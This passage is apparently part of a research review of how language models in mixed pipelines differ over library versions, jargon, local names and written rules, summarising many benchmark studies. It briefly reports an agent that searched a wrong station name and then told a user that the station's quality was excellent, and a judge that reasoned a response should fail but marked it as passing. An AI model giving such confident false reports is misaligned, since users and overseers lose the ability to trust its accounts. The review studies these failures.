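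Outdated training explains only part of the remaining failures, though. Even with documentation, reasoning and checking, 976 of the 2,970 programs failed, and only about 32 of the failures used just the old function. Many others called the new function with the wrong inputs or relied on behavior it doesn't have. Some of those mistakes may come from old conventions, as in the PyTorch example, but others look like ordinary coding errors. The models were weak by current standards, so newer ones may make better use of the same documentation.

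### Which versions models choose

In those experiments, the prompt included information about the change. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead asked models to name a version of their choice. The shop's coder is in a similar position when the planner writes "current".

They gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow, posted between 2020 and the start of 2026 and covering 267 Python libraries. In one format, the model had to write a version number in a comment beside each library it used. In the other, it had to list the libraries in a separate requirements file, where a version number is customary but optional.

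GPT-5.4 named a version for 95% of libraries when it listed them in the comments, but for only 6% when it listed them in the file. When a file gives no version, the installer normally picks the newest one available, so the same model could use an old release or the current one depending on where it wrote the list.

In the comments, the models tended to name the same few releases. Across all models, 75% of the version numbers for `requests` were 2.31.0, and 43% of those for `numpy` were 1.24.3. About 11% of all library mentions included a version that didn't match any published release. Most of these were invented numbers that followed the library's usual numbering pattern.

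The median version each model chose was released 9 to 31 months before the model's stated cutoff. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this lag to the training data, where releases that have been out for years appear far more often than new ones. If they're right, training a model on later data won't bring its choices fully up to date.

However, both ends of the range are uncertain. The researchers found published cutoffs for only four of the models and asked the other six for theirs. The 9-month lag for Kimi K2.5 and the 31-month lag for Qwen3.5-397B are both based on the models' own answers, and the OLMo 2 experiments show that a model's statements about dates can reflect its fine-tuning more than its main training data. The lag of about 16 months for GPT-5.4 is more reliable because its cutoff is published.

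Six models named numpy 2.2.5, released in April 2025, although their reported cutoffs were between April 2024 and January 2025. The researchers conclude that the models guessed the next number in the series. But four of the six cutoffs came from the models themselves and may be wrong, so some of these models may have seen the release in training.

The table shows the results for the comment format. The last two columns cover 724 problems from BigCodeBench, a separate set of Python tasks with tests. "Supplied versions" means that the prompt included a suitable version number for each library.

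| Model | Cutoff (* = from asking the model) | Libraries with a version named | Tasks with a known vulnerability | Tests passed, own versions | Tests passed, supplied versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | 95% | 46.2% | 48.6% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 | 88% | 50.5% | 7.3% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Jan 2025 | 91% | 50.7% | 18.2% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | May 2025* | 70% | 54.0% | 15.6% | 41.3% |
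| Kimi K2.5 | Apr 2024* | 72% | 55.7% | 13.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Jan 2026* | 94% | 50.4% | 9.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Dec 2024* | 62% | 51.7% | 6.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | Dec 2024* | 27% | 36.7% | 16.2% | 41.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Jun 2024* | 91% | 52.1% | 6.5% | 45.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Aug 2024 | 58% | 51.7% | 8.1% | 32.4% |

For every model, more than a third of tasks involved a library version with at least one security flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. Between 63% and 75% of these versions had a flaw rated high or critical. Most of the flaws were public before the models' training cutoffs, so the cutoffs can't fully explain the problem. A model may have been trained on text about a flaw without connecting it to the version number it writes.

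These figures reflect the study's method as well as the models' choices. When a model named no version, the study checked the latest release as of February 2026 instead, which is probably why the very recent Django 6.0.1 tops the list of vulnerable versions. This effect must be small for GPT-5.4, which named almost every version itself and still had a vulnerable one in 46.2% of tasks. The study also included only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, and a recorded flaw doesn't necessarily put a given program at risk.

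On BigCodeBench, nine of the ten models passed fewer than 20% of tests with the library versions they chose. Most of the programs never started because the libraries failed to install. This was probably because the researchers ran everything on Python 3.12, which no longer includes a component that many older libraries need to install. In a repeat of the experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 38.25% of tests on Python 3.10 and 16.73% on 3.12. GPT-5.4 passed 49.69% on 3.12 but only 12.55% on 3.14.

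An old version number can therefore be a reasonable choice for one machine and fail on another. To check whether the versions were at fault, the researchers kept the code the same and tried versions up to three releases earlier or later. This fixed 17% to 55% of the installation failures they examined, depending on the model. Some failures had a different cause, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.5 often wrote invalid code when they had to add the comments.

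Because of this clustering, two models with different cutoffs in a mixed pipeline may both take "current" to mean version 2.31.0 of requests. Their interpretations then match, but both may be years behind the user.

### Naming the version isn't always enough

A planner could write the version number instead of "current". The coder would then have to write code that works with that version, which is a different skill from choosing a version.

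Models did poorly on early benchmarks of version-specific coding. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored over 50 points lower on VersiCode, which covers 300 libraries, than on ordinary coding tests. On GitChameleon, from 2024, it solved 39.9% of 116 problems, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. The best systems scored 48% to 51% on the 328 problems in GitChameleon 2.0.

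*LibEvoBench* (2026) tested more recent models on several major versions of popular Python libraries, separating interfaces that changed between versions from those that stayed the same. Even the strongest models were 7 to 10 points less accurate on the changed interfaces, and most models did worse on these as the library version got newer. The version stated in the prompt had little effect on most models' answers. The accuracy gap is much smaller than the failures in older benchmarks, but the tests differ too much to show how fast models have improved.

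The required library version can also be older than the one a model usually writes for. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces *VersionExec*, a test set in which models must adapt code written for newer libraries to run on older ones. It excludes any task where a model's solution works in both, so passing requires changes specific to the older release. A coding model with a late cutoff could fail to make such changes at a company that rarely updates its software.

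### How much supplied information and search can fix

The largest gains came from giving models exact version numbers. For each library, Wang, Wu and colleagues looked up the most recent release without known flaws, or the least flawed one if none was clean, and put it in the prompt. The share of tasks with a known vulnerability fell from 36.7–55.7% to 10.9–27.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's test pass rate rose from 7.3% to 45.9%. GPT-5.4 didn't improve, probably because the versions it chose already installed and its remaining failures came from the code.

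Asking models in general terms to avoid vulnerable versions barely improved security, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share of affected tasks rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Like "use the latest version", this instruction requires the receiver to recall facts that the planner can look up instead.

In this study, supplying documentation as well as the version number made little difference. The researchers retrieved descriptions of 20 functions for each library by matching them to the wording of the question, which often won't mention the functions the program needs. With these descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 41.9% of tests, slightly fewer than with the version number alone. Ashik and colleagues saw much larger gains from documentation, but they supplied the exact page for the relevant function.

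A pipeline can also correct the code after the model writes it. Wang, Huang and colleagues automatically replaced a deprecated function's name and had the model rewrite the rest of the line, including the inputs. This fixed more than 85% of deprecated uses for every open model they tested. The method needs a list of old and new names, and it wouldn't catch a new function used with the old order of inputs.

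None of these experiments let a model choose when to use a search tool. Search could supply the same version numbers and documentation, so the gains above suggest how much search could help when it finds the right page. But the coder has to start the search, and it may not do so if it treats 5.4 as the client's current version.

Supplying a version number can also do harm if the sender recalls it from training data. If a planner writes "5.9" when a newer version is out, the coder will probably install 5.9 as told. It might have checked for the newest release if the message had said "current".

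## Do models understand jargon and local names in the same way?

Jargon is often harder to interpret consistently than a reference to version 6.2 of a public library, which is the same release for everyone and which a model with a search tool can look up. "Client" has several established senses, so two models may interpret it differently even if both have learned the word. If the shop's team calls its checkout service "Kestrel" (an invented name), a model without the team's context can't tell what the name refers to. A word coined last month may be in one model's training data but not another's, and a word that a model coins itself may not be in any model's training data.

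If the coder replies that it doesn't know what Kestrel is, the planner can explain. A mismatch occurs when the coder guesses and carries on. Most tests of jargon count "don't know" and a confident wrong guess as the same failure, so they measure what models don't know better than how often two models would act on different meanings.

### Terms with several established senses

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions of software terms from an international standard and made a false version of each, either by deleting a phrase or by swapping in related but wrong words. Five models then judged whether each definition was correct.

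All five models were better at rejecting false definitions than at accepting true ones. Most tended to find or invent faults in correct definitions, but Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed a problem and accepted the definition anyway. Opus 4.6 and one of the stricter models would probably return different verdicts on the same glossary.

The models may differ in how strictly they judge definitions rather than in how they understand the terms. Some of the false definitions are only loose. One describes a hyperparameter as a "variable used to define the structure and how it is trained", which omits the words "of a neural network". A model might also reject a correct definition because it applies another standard sense of the term. The models only judged definitions, so their answers don't show which sense each would use in a task.

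Acronyms show more clearly whether models understand jargon in the same way, because each model has to choose one expansion. In a hospital note, "PT" could stand for patient, physical therapy or prothrombin time. *ACE-ICD* (2025) tested how well models of different sizes find and expand acronyms in clinical text. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, found 84.5% of them, and the largest, with 70 billion, found 90.5%. But the smallest expanded only 18.8% correctly, compared with 60.8% for the largest.

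If both figures cover the same acronyms, the large model was right and the small one wrong on at least 42% of them. A small model in a pipeline will therefore usually recognise an abbreviation but expand it wrongly. The result doesn't show how models of similar size compare, or whether two models that misread an acronym expand it the same way.

### Different explanations, same code

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested what happens when a specialist term replaces a familiar word. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, and had Claude Sonnet 4 replace one word at a time with an obscure technical term, up to ten times per problem. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote code for the edited problems, which the researchers ran on the original tests. Code that passed therefore solved the original problem, regardless of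 what the new term was supposed to change.

The code passed in 56% of cases when the prompt kept the function's descriptive name, and in 46% when a neutral name replaced it. One task was to count the segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". The edits changed "characters" to "glyphs", "phonemes" and eventually "morphemes", which are the smallest meaningful parts of words. All six models still split the text at spaces.

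This answer was arguably right, because a run of non-space morphemes also ends at a space, so the count stays the same. Ismailov and Asanova treat it as a failure to adapt, though they acknowledge that some edited problems may still fit the original tests. A pass can therefore mean that a model ignored the new term or correctly treated it as irrelevant. Failures are ambiguous too, because the models couldn't solve roughly 8% to 15% of the problems even before the edits.

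The researchers also examined the explanations from the three models that think before answering. They converted each explanation into a vector and measured its distance from the explanation for the unedited problem. A distance of 0 means the wording is the same, and above about 0.30 a reader would notice the difference. More than half of the explanations with a distance of 0.30 or more came with code that still passed the original tests.

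Jargon caused only part of that movement, because hiding the function's name had already produced a median distance of about 0.24 before any technical terms appeared. Still, if the coder's explanation discusses morphemes, a planner reading it can't conclude that the code handles them. Two models could also describe a task in different terms and do the same thing, so comparing their explanations could suggest a mismatch where none exists.

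In just over 60% of cases, the models' programs either all passed or all failed. This is weak evidence that the models agreed on the terms, since two programs can fail for different reasons. The mixed results in the remaining cases are also weak evidence that the models disagreed, because each model wrote only one program per prompt, at a temperature of 0.7, so the differences could come from random sampling.

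### Names that exist in one organisation

Some ordinary words have local meanings. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026) gives the example of "qualified opportunity", a common business phrase that each firm defines by its own rules. Two models could agree on the general sense and both apply the wrong test, since the phrase contains no unfamiliar word that might prompt either to ask a question. The paper argues this point but doesn't measure it.

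Other local names are codes. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a temperature sensor on a factory line that engineers call TT-4201. The same sensor appears as %IW64 in the machine's control program and as ReflowZone4 in the production software. A model that receives data under all three names may treat them as three sensors.

Chethan, who works at Siemens, found related problems while checking a factory analytics platform with several agents. Its tools accepted any text as the name of a machine or area, so agents could refer to the same one as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". Only one of these names matched the official list. Nothing ensured that the agents used the same version of that list, so one could work from an old set of stations while another used a new one. Chethan calls the result "semantic drift", a phrase that already has several other meanings.

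These are field observations with no counts, and Chethan doesn't say whether the agents ran on different models. Two copies of one model could also end up using different names if the tool accepted both. The observations show how a pipeline lets names diverge, but not that differences in training cause the divergence.

On a second platform, a single agent running on Qwen3-32B gave a false answer after searching for the wrong station name. A user had asked about quality problems at the bonding station, which the database listed as S4, but the agent searched for "BOND-1". No station had that name, so the search returned nothing, and the agent reported that the bonding station's quality was excellent. The station actually had the highest rate of quality problems on the line that week.

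### How a shared ontology constrains a tool call

An ontology is an agreed list of the things in some domain, with their names and the relations between them. Chethan's are data files of about 700 to 770 lines, one per industry, that list stations, products, types of defect, required certificates and so on. Software between the agent and the database uses the file in three steps:

1. *Resolve* checks the name in the agent's request against the file. If there is no match, the request never reaches the database, and the agent receives an error with the valid names.
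2. *Contextualize* retrieves what the file records about the matching entry, such as the defects that can occur at that station and the regulations that apply to it.
3. *Annotate* attaches this context to the result, along with the version of the file.

In the BOND-1 case, the agent would receive the options S1 to S6 and could try again with S4. All agents in a session also have to use the same version, because a valid name can still mean different things in different files. S4, for example, is the bonding station in the aerospace file and the tablet compression station in the pharmaceutical one.

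Chethan tested the approach in a controlled experiment on simulated data from six industries. Qwen3-32B answered 72 questions, 12 per industry, at temperature 0. The questions used everyday names such as "the bonding station". In one condition, the tools accepted any text as an identifier. In the other, the model had to choose from the names in the ontology.

| Tool inputs | Questions | Invented identifiers | Correct results |
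|---|---|---|---|
| Any text | 72 | 31 (43%) | 14 (19%) |
| Names from the ontology | 72 | 0 | 72 (100%) |

With free text, the share of invented identifiers ranged from 33% to 50% across the industries. The account of the other failures is inconsistent. The results table lists 27 valid searches that found nothing separately from the 31 invented identifiers, but the text counts the 27 searches that found nothing among those 31. Three of the 14 results counted as correct used an identifier for the wrong industry.

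The software rejects any name that isn't on the list, which makes the fall from 43% to 0% less impressive. A plain list of allowed values, which most tool systems already support, would probably have removed most of the errors too, as Chethan acknowledges. It is more informative that the model picked the right entry all 72 times, because the check would also have accepted a wrong entry from the list, such as S3 instead of S4. But five of the six ontologies had only six stations and the largest had 14, so choosing was easier than it would be in a real factory with hundreds.

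The experiment used one model, so it measured how often that model guessed at local names but didn't test whether two models would guess differently. A shared list should help whether or not they would, because models would choose from the same options instead of guessing.

In the shop, the coder's update tool could accept only "payment-library" or "customer-app". A request to update "client" would return an error instead of changing the wrong program. The coder would still have to pick one of the two if the planner wrote "client", so the planner should use the listed name. Someone at the shop has to write the list. Chethan estimates that this takes four to eight hours per industry once the information is available, plus one to three days to gather it. The work could take much longer at an older factory with undocumented names, and two departments may first have to agree on what "cycle time"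 means.

### Words newer than the model

A model's knowledge of new words depends on its training cutoff. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 Korean words and phrases, with the year each first appeared, and asked 21 models to define up to 2,504 of them.

The 13 commercial models correctly defined 34.7% of the words that appeared before their training cutoffs and 11.1% of those that appeared later. When the prompt included a sentence that used the word, these figures rose to 51.7% and 31.2%. Five models that the researchers followed year by year defined only 13% to 30% of the words from the year of their own cutoff, which is consistent with models' knowledge lagging behind their stated cutoffs.

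Models with similar cutoffs also differed widely. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite all have cutoffs between January and March 2026, but they scored 57.5%, 40.8% and 32.9% on words from before those dates. So for at least about a quarter of all the words tested, GPT-5.6 Sol must have given a correct definition when Flash-Lite didn't. With a sentence of context, the scores were 70.0%, 62.2% and 45.3%. Sonnet 5 was closer to GPT-5.6 Sol with context, but Flash-Lite was about as far behind as before. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because fewer words had a suitable sentence.

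These results don't establish that the models gave the words different meanings. The prompt allowed "don't know" as an answer, and both that answer and partly correct definitions counted as wrong. Repeat runs of four models also gave a different verdict on 12% to 21% of individual items.

Models can also use a word plausibly without being able to define it. When Kim and colleagues removed the new word from a sentence and offered four options for the blank, models chose correctly 85.9% of the time even for words they had failed to define. A receiving model could therefore repeat a sender's new term in a sensible sentence and still not know what to do.

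A new word can cause problems even when it means almost the same as an existing one. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites 2024 work by Zheng and colleagues in which replacing one word with a new near-synonym cut machine translation performance by almost half on average. The models tested are old, but a planner loses nothing by using the established word.

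### Words that models coin

Kim and colleagues also tested whether models would invent words. They put four copies of one model in a simulated online community, based on one where a real Korean word had emerged, and had them talk over twelve episodes. Without further prompting, the copies settled on a new name in 8% to 24% of sessions across the three models tested this way. Giving the copies personas and reminding them of the ways to form Korean words raised the rate to between 88% and 94%.

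About 32% of the names were abbreviations, twice the share among the words people coined for the same things. The reminder explains part of this, because a version that mentioned only shortening raised the share to 44%. Abbreviations could be a poor choice for a mixed pipeline because they drop most of the parts that would help an outsider work out the meaning. The group of words with the most abbreviations and blends was also the hardest for models to define. A receiver that joined later would lack both the missing parts and the conversation that explained them.

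### Ordinary words with a meaning for models

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. A language model stores each vocabulary item as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding. Each training example paired a request for an answer of the kind named by the new word with a one-sentence answer. After training, the new word reliably made Gemma answer in about one sentence.

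This word can't pass to another model as text, because it exists only in Gemma's altered vocabulary. But the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, and one was the English word "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because the connection looks odd to people but affects the model's behaviour.

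The effect carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Strange words don't always shorten answers, since asking Gemma for a "record" answer, another of its suggestions, left the average at 42.8. Hewitt and colleagues describe the experiment as informal, and it covers one word and two models from the same company, which may share training data or methods. They also didn't ask people what a "lack answer" might be, and some might guess a short one. We don't yet know whether "lack" would shorten answers from a Claude or GPT model.

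A full description worked better than a synonym. The researchers had Gemma answer a questionnaire about each of seven new words, had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn each set of answers into an instruction, and then gave Gemma that instruction without the new word. On a scale where 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples, these instructions averaged 83%, compared with 92% for the trained words and 39% for the best single synonyms. Most of the meaning was preserved when one model wrote the instruction and another followed it, although both models again came from the same company.

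Hewitt and colleagues also defined new words through the prompt alone, with ten examples each. Averaged over five words, the effect on the same scale was 46% for Gemma, 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemma's lower score may reflect its small size. But for a word that meant using "like" as often as possible, Flash reached 140% and Pro 83%, and ability probably doesn't explain that gap, since both models can clearly write "like". The examples showed the habit but not how far to take it. A target such as one "like" per sentence would have left less room for the two models to differ.

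## Do models apply the same written rule in the same way?

A shared list of names can settle what "client" refers to, but not what counts as "harmful". Standing rules, which apply to every task a model handles, often depend on such judgments. For example, a company might tell its models to avoid harmful content, keep replies appropriate and respect the user's intent. These rules can't anticipate every case, so they leave part of the decision to the model. Fine-tuning shapes that decision, and companies fine-tune their models differently.

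Suppose every model in the shop's pipeline has the rule "never send customers anything misleading" in its prompt. One model drafts a refund email that contains only true statements but leaves out a fee the customer didn't ask about. A reviewing model from another company blocks the email because the omission could mislead. The first model will keep writing emails that the reviewer rejects, because the two models apply the rule differently.

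### Twelve models without a common rule

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for requests on which models behave differently. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models then wrote requests in which the two values conflict. For example, one user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The models also wrote two variants of each request in which the user leans towards one of the values. After filtering, the researchers had over 410,000 requests, about 300,000 of them distinct enough to draw different behaviour.

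Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and placed each model's answer on it. The disagreement on a request x is the larger of two standard deviations:

D(x) = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

The researchers treated a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high. Six answers at 2 and six at 5 would give exactly 1.5. Eleven answers at 6 and one at 0 would give 1.66, so a single extreme model can be enough to bring a request above the threshold.

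Twelve models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. The researchers designed every request to force a choice, so this count is a poor guide to how often models diverge in ordinary use. The models also received only the request, so the results don't show that they read a rule differently. Their developers had trained them towards different documents, so the divergence reflects different values or default behaviours, much as it does when an instruction omits a requirement.

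A model's stated values may also be an unreliable guide to its choices. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how models rank 16 values in the abstract with what they choose in dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to pick a winner in every abstract comparison, and about 0.7 when it could also answer "depends" or "equal". When models could decline to choose in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Putting a model's own ranking in its standing instructions didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it. Adding a list of priorities to a shared prompt may therefore do little to make two models choose alike.

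Five of the twelve models are easier to compare because they come from OpenAI, which trains all its models to follow one published document, the OpenAI Model Spec. All five answers broke the spec or were doubtful under it in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where the five models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues take the higher rate as a sign of contradictions or gaps in the spec, since five varied answers should usually include an acceptable one. But the rate may also be higher because requests that models disagree on are harder to answer well.

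### Three judges with one document

Those verdicts came from Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the full OpenAI document with the same request and response, and judged whether the response was compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. This comes much closer to testing whether models read a rule differently, because only the model changes.

Of 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5% of responses and with Gemini on 72.4%, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8%.

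Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for it. Suppose two judges check 100 replies, with these invented results:

| | Judge B flags | Judge B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 26 | 14 |
| Judge A passes | 14 | 46 |

They agree on 72 replies. Each flags 40%, so if they had picked replies at random, they would still have agreed on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of them. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judges cover:

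κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two judges. The three judges of the OpenAI document flagged 40% of responses on average and agreed 72% of the time, so their Fleiss' kappa is 0.42, which researchers conventionally call moderate. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports 86.7% agreement between a model judge and human annotators on its own rubric (a written set of scoring criteria), which gives a kappa of 0.71.

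Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when violations are rare. If two judges each flag 5 replies in 100 but never the same reply, they agree on 90% of replies, yet their kappa is slightly below zero.

Claude's stricter overall standard explains only part of the disagreement. The published figures imply that Claude flagged about 22.5% of responses that o3 passed, while o3 flagged about 10% that Claude passed. If strictness were the only difference, nearly all the disagreements would be over responses that Claude flagged and o3 passed.

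In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response gave a detailed outline that omitted both. o3 passed it because everything in the outline was correct. Claude flagged it because leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the document's requirement of factual accuracy. The judges disagreed about whether an omission can be inaccurate, as do the shop's two models in the case of the refund email.

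Claude was the more lenient judge in another case. A user asked for a bank's formula for approving loans, and the response gave a simplified teaching example. Claude accepted it as educational, while o3 treated it as financial advice and flagged the missing disclaimer. The judges disagreed about whether the disclaimer requirement applied at all. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases themselves and attribute most of the disagreements to interpretation rather than oversight.

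### How much of the disagreement comes from changing the model

A judge can also disagree with itself. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving six models short written principles and pairs of answers, and asking which answer each principle favoured. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they picked the same answer 73.0% of the time. The figure for a single model compared with itself was 80.5%. Changing the model therefore raised disagreement from 19.5% to 27%, so more than two thirds of the disagreement between models might have occurred with one model alone. That share could be smaller for the OpenAI document, which is far more detailed than a one-line principle.

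Rewording a rule can also change a verdict. In a case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a DeepSeek model passed an agent's behaviour three times out of three under a safety policy, and passed it again when the policy was rewritten in the passive voice. Under another rewrite meant to preserve the meaning, it flagged the same behaviour as a copyright violation. A coordinating model that paraphrases the rules before sending them on could therefore cause even two copies of one model to reach different verdicts.

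Sometimes a judge reads the rule correctly and still gives the wrong verdict. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a criterion that fails any response that asks the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that a test response asked such questions and should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. In a pipeline that records only the verdict, this error would look like a misreading of the rule.

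Models can agree closely, at least on some measures. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four model judges scored other models' work on legal tasks for magistrates and ranked those models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984, where 1 is perfect. However, a ranking averages over many answers, so the judges could have produced the same order while differing on individual answers, and a pipeline usually acts on one verdict at a time.

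### Rules that don't say which criterion wins

Models can agree on every criterion and still reach different verdicts if the rule doesn't rank the criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one answer to a travel question offers two options and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in a few words. Two criteria favour the longer answer and two favour the shorter one. If the first two have weights of 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result, and the rubric permits either weighting.

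The next test used an explicit rule. A judge could pick an answer only if it was better on at least one of five criteria and worse on none. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to call the result undetermined, and the prompt prohibited majority voting. The prompt listed which answer won each criterion, so the judges didn't have to evaluate any text.

Six open models, run without a reasoning step, made no mistakes on the easy cases. On the 1,345 conflicts, they broke the rule at rates from 8.9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81.1% for GLM-4-9B. When Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, GLM picked the same answer both times in only 176 conflicts, compared with 1,091 violations in the original order, so much of its behaviour depended on answer position. Across all the models, every choice that stayed the same after the swap went to the answer that won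 more criteria, even though the prompt had ruled out deciding by majority vote.

This is a failure to carry out a clear rule, and reasoning nearly removed it. On a similar test, three models that reasoned before judging broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't supply a priority that is missing from the rubric. When GPT-6.1 Sol judged real text using a rubric that left the trade-off open, it picked a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. The next model in a pipeline would receive a verdict that looks as if it came from the rubric alone.

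*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) finds that judge models give different verdicts when they apply a set of rules all at once than when they apply the rules one at a time. Two steps in a pipeline may therefore disagree, even if they use the same model, when one checks the whole policy and the other checks it clause by clause.

### Measuring ambiguity and rewriting the rule

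He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, treat disagreement among reasonable readers as a measure of how ambiguous a rule is. If P(y) is the share of readers who reach verdict y in some scenario, the disagreement is the entropy

H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

With two possible verdicts, this measure is 0 when all the readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. For five readers, it is 0.72 for a four-to-one split and 0.97 for a three-to-two split.

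In one study, five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85% of them.

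A single dissent among the five models is enough to prevent consensus, so if each model departed from an obvious answer at random 13% of the time, about half of all conversations would lack consensus. The differences between rules are more informative, because the same five models applied all of them.

He et al. first tried to reduce disagreement by giving the models one of 12 instructions for interpreting a rule. The instructions were based on principles that courts use, such as reading a text narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. By default, all five models leaned towards broad readings, though to different degrees, and most leaned towards narrow readings on a few rules. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed the most, or close to it, when they had no instruction. How much an instruction helped depended on the rule. Many reduced disagreement on "minimize assumptions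 about the user", but only a few did on the rule about humanity's benefit.

Next, they had a small model rewrite five rules, using two methods. The first generated ten candidate versions per round and kept the one with the lowest entropy. The second trained the small model with a reward for agreement and a penalty for changing too much of the text. The table shows the best results, with the rules abridged.

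| Original rule: a response must... | Rewritten rule: a response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy and property | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
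| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The readers in this experiment were all one model, Qwen2.5-32B, following each of the 12 interpretive instructions in turn. The rewrites made its verdicts depend less on which instruction it followed, but they may not make different models agree.

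The first rewrite also changes what the rule requires. A reply to a maths question neither opposes nor promotes torture, so it clearly passes the new version, but readers could reasonably disagree about whether it complies with the original. (One passage of the paper describes this change the other way round.) Most of the seven people who reviewed the rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning in the versions shown here. A stricter check could prompt a model for scenarios that comply with one version of a policy and violate the other, as *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) does.

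The last two rewrites are harder to explain, since "prioritize" isn't obviously clearer than "minimize". Entropy measures only whether readers reach the same verdict, so it would also be low if nearly every ordinary reply failed the new rule because few replies do anything to reduce global risks.

Detailed rules have reduced disagreement between models. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco compared one-paragraph definitions of harmful content with structured documents that add exclusions, decision steps and examples. The harassment document is over 300 lines long. They report how often other models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether a conversation showed an intent to harass.

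| Model | Disagreements per 1,000 with the paragraph | Disagreements per 1,000 with the full document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

The drop for GPT-5.4 Mini is the 57-fold reduction reported in the paper's abstract. By the logic of the clarification test, most of the original disagreement came from models filling in a short definition differently. But the longer document also excludes fiction, insults aimed at an AI and other borderline cases, so fewer conversations count as harassment. With fewer conversations flagged, there is less room for disagreement even if the judges apply the definition no more consistently. A kappa for each version would help separate the two effects.

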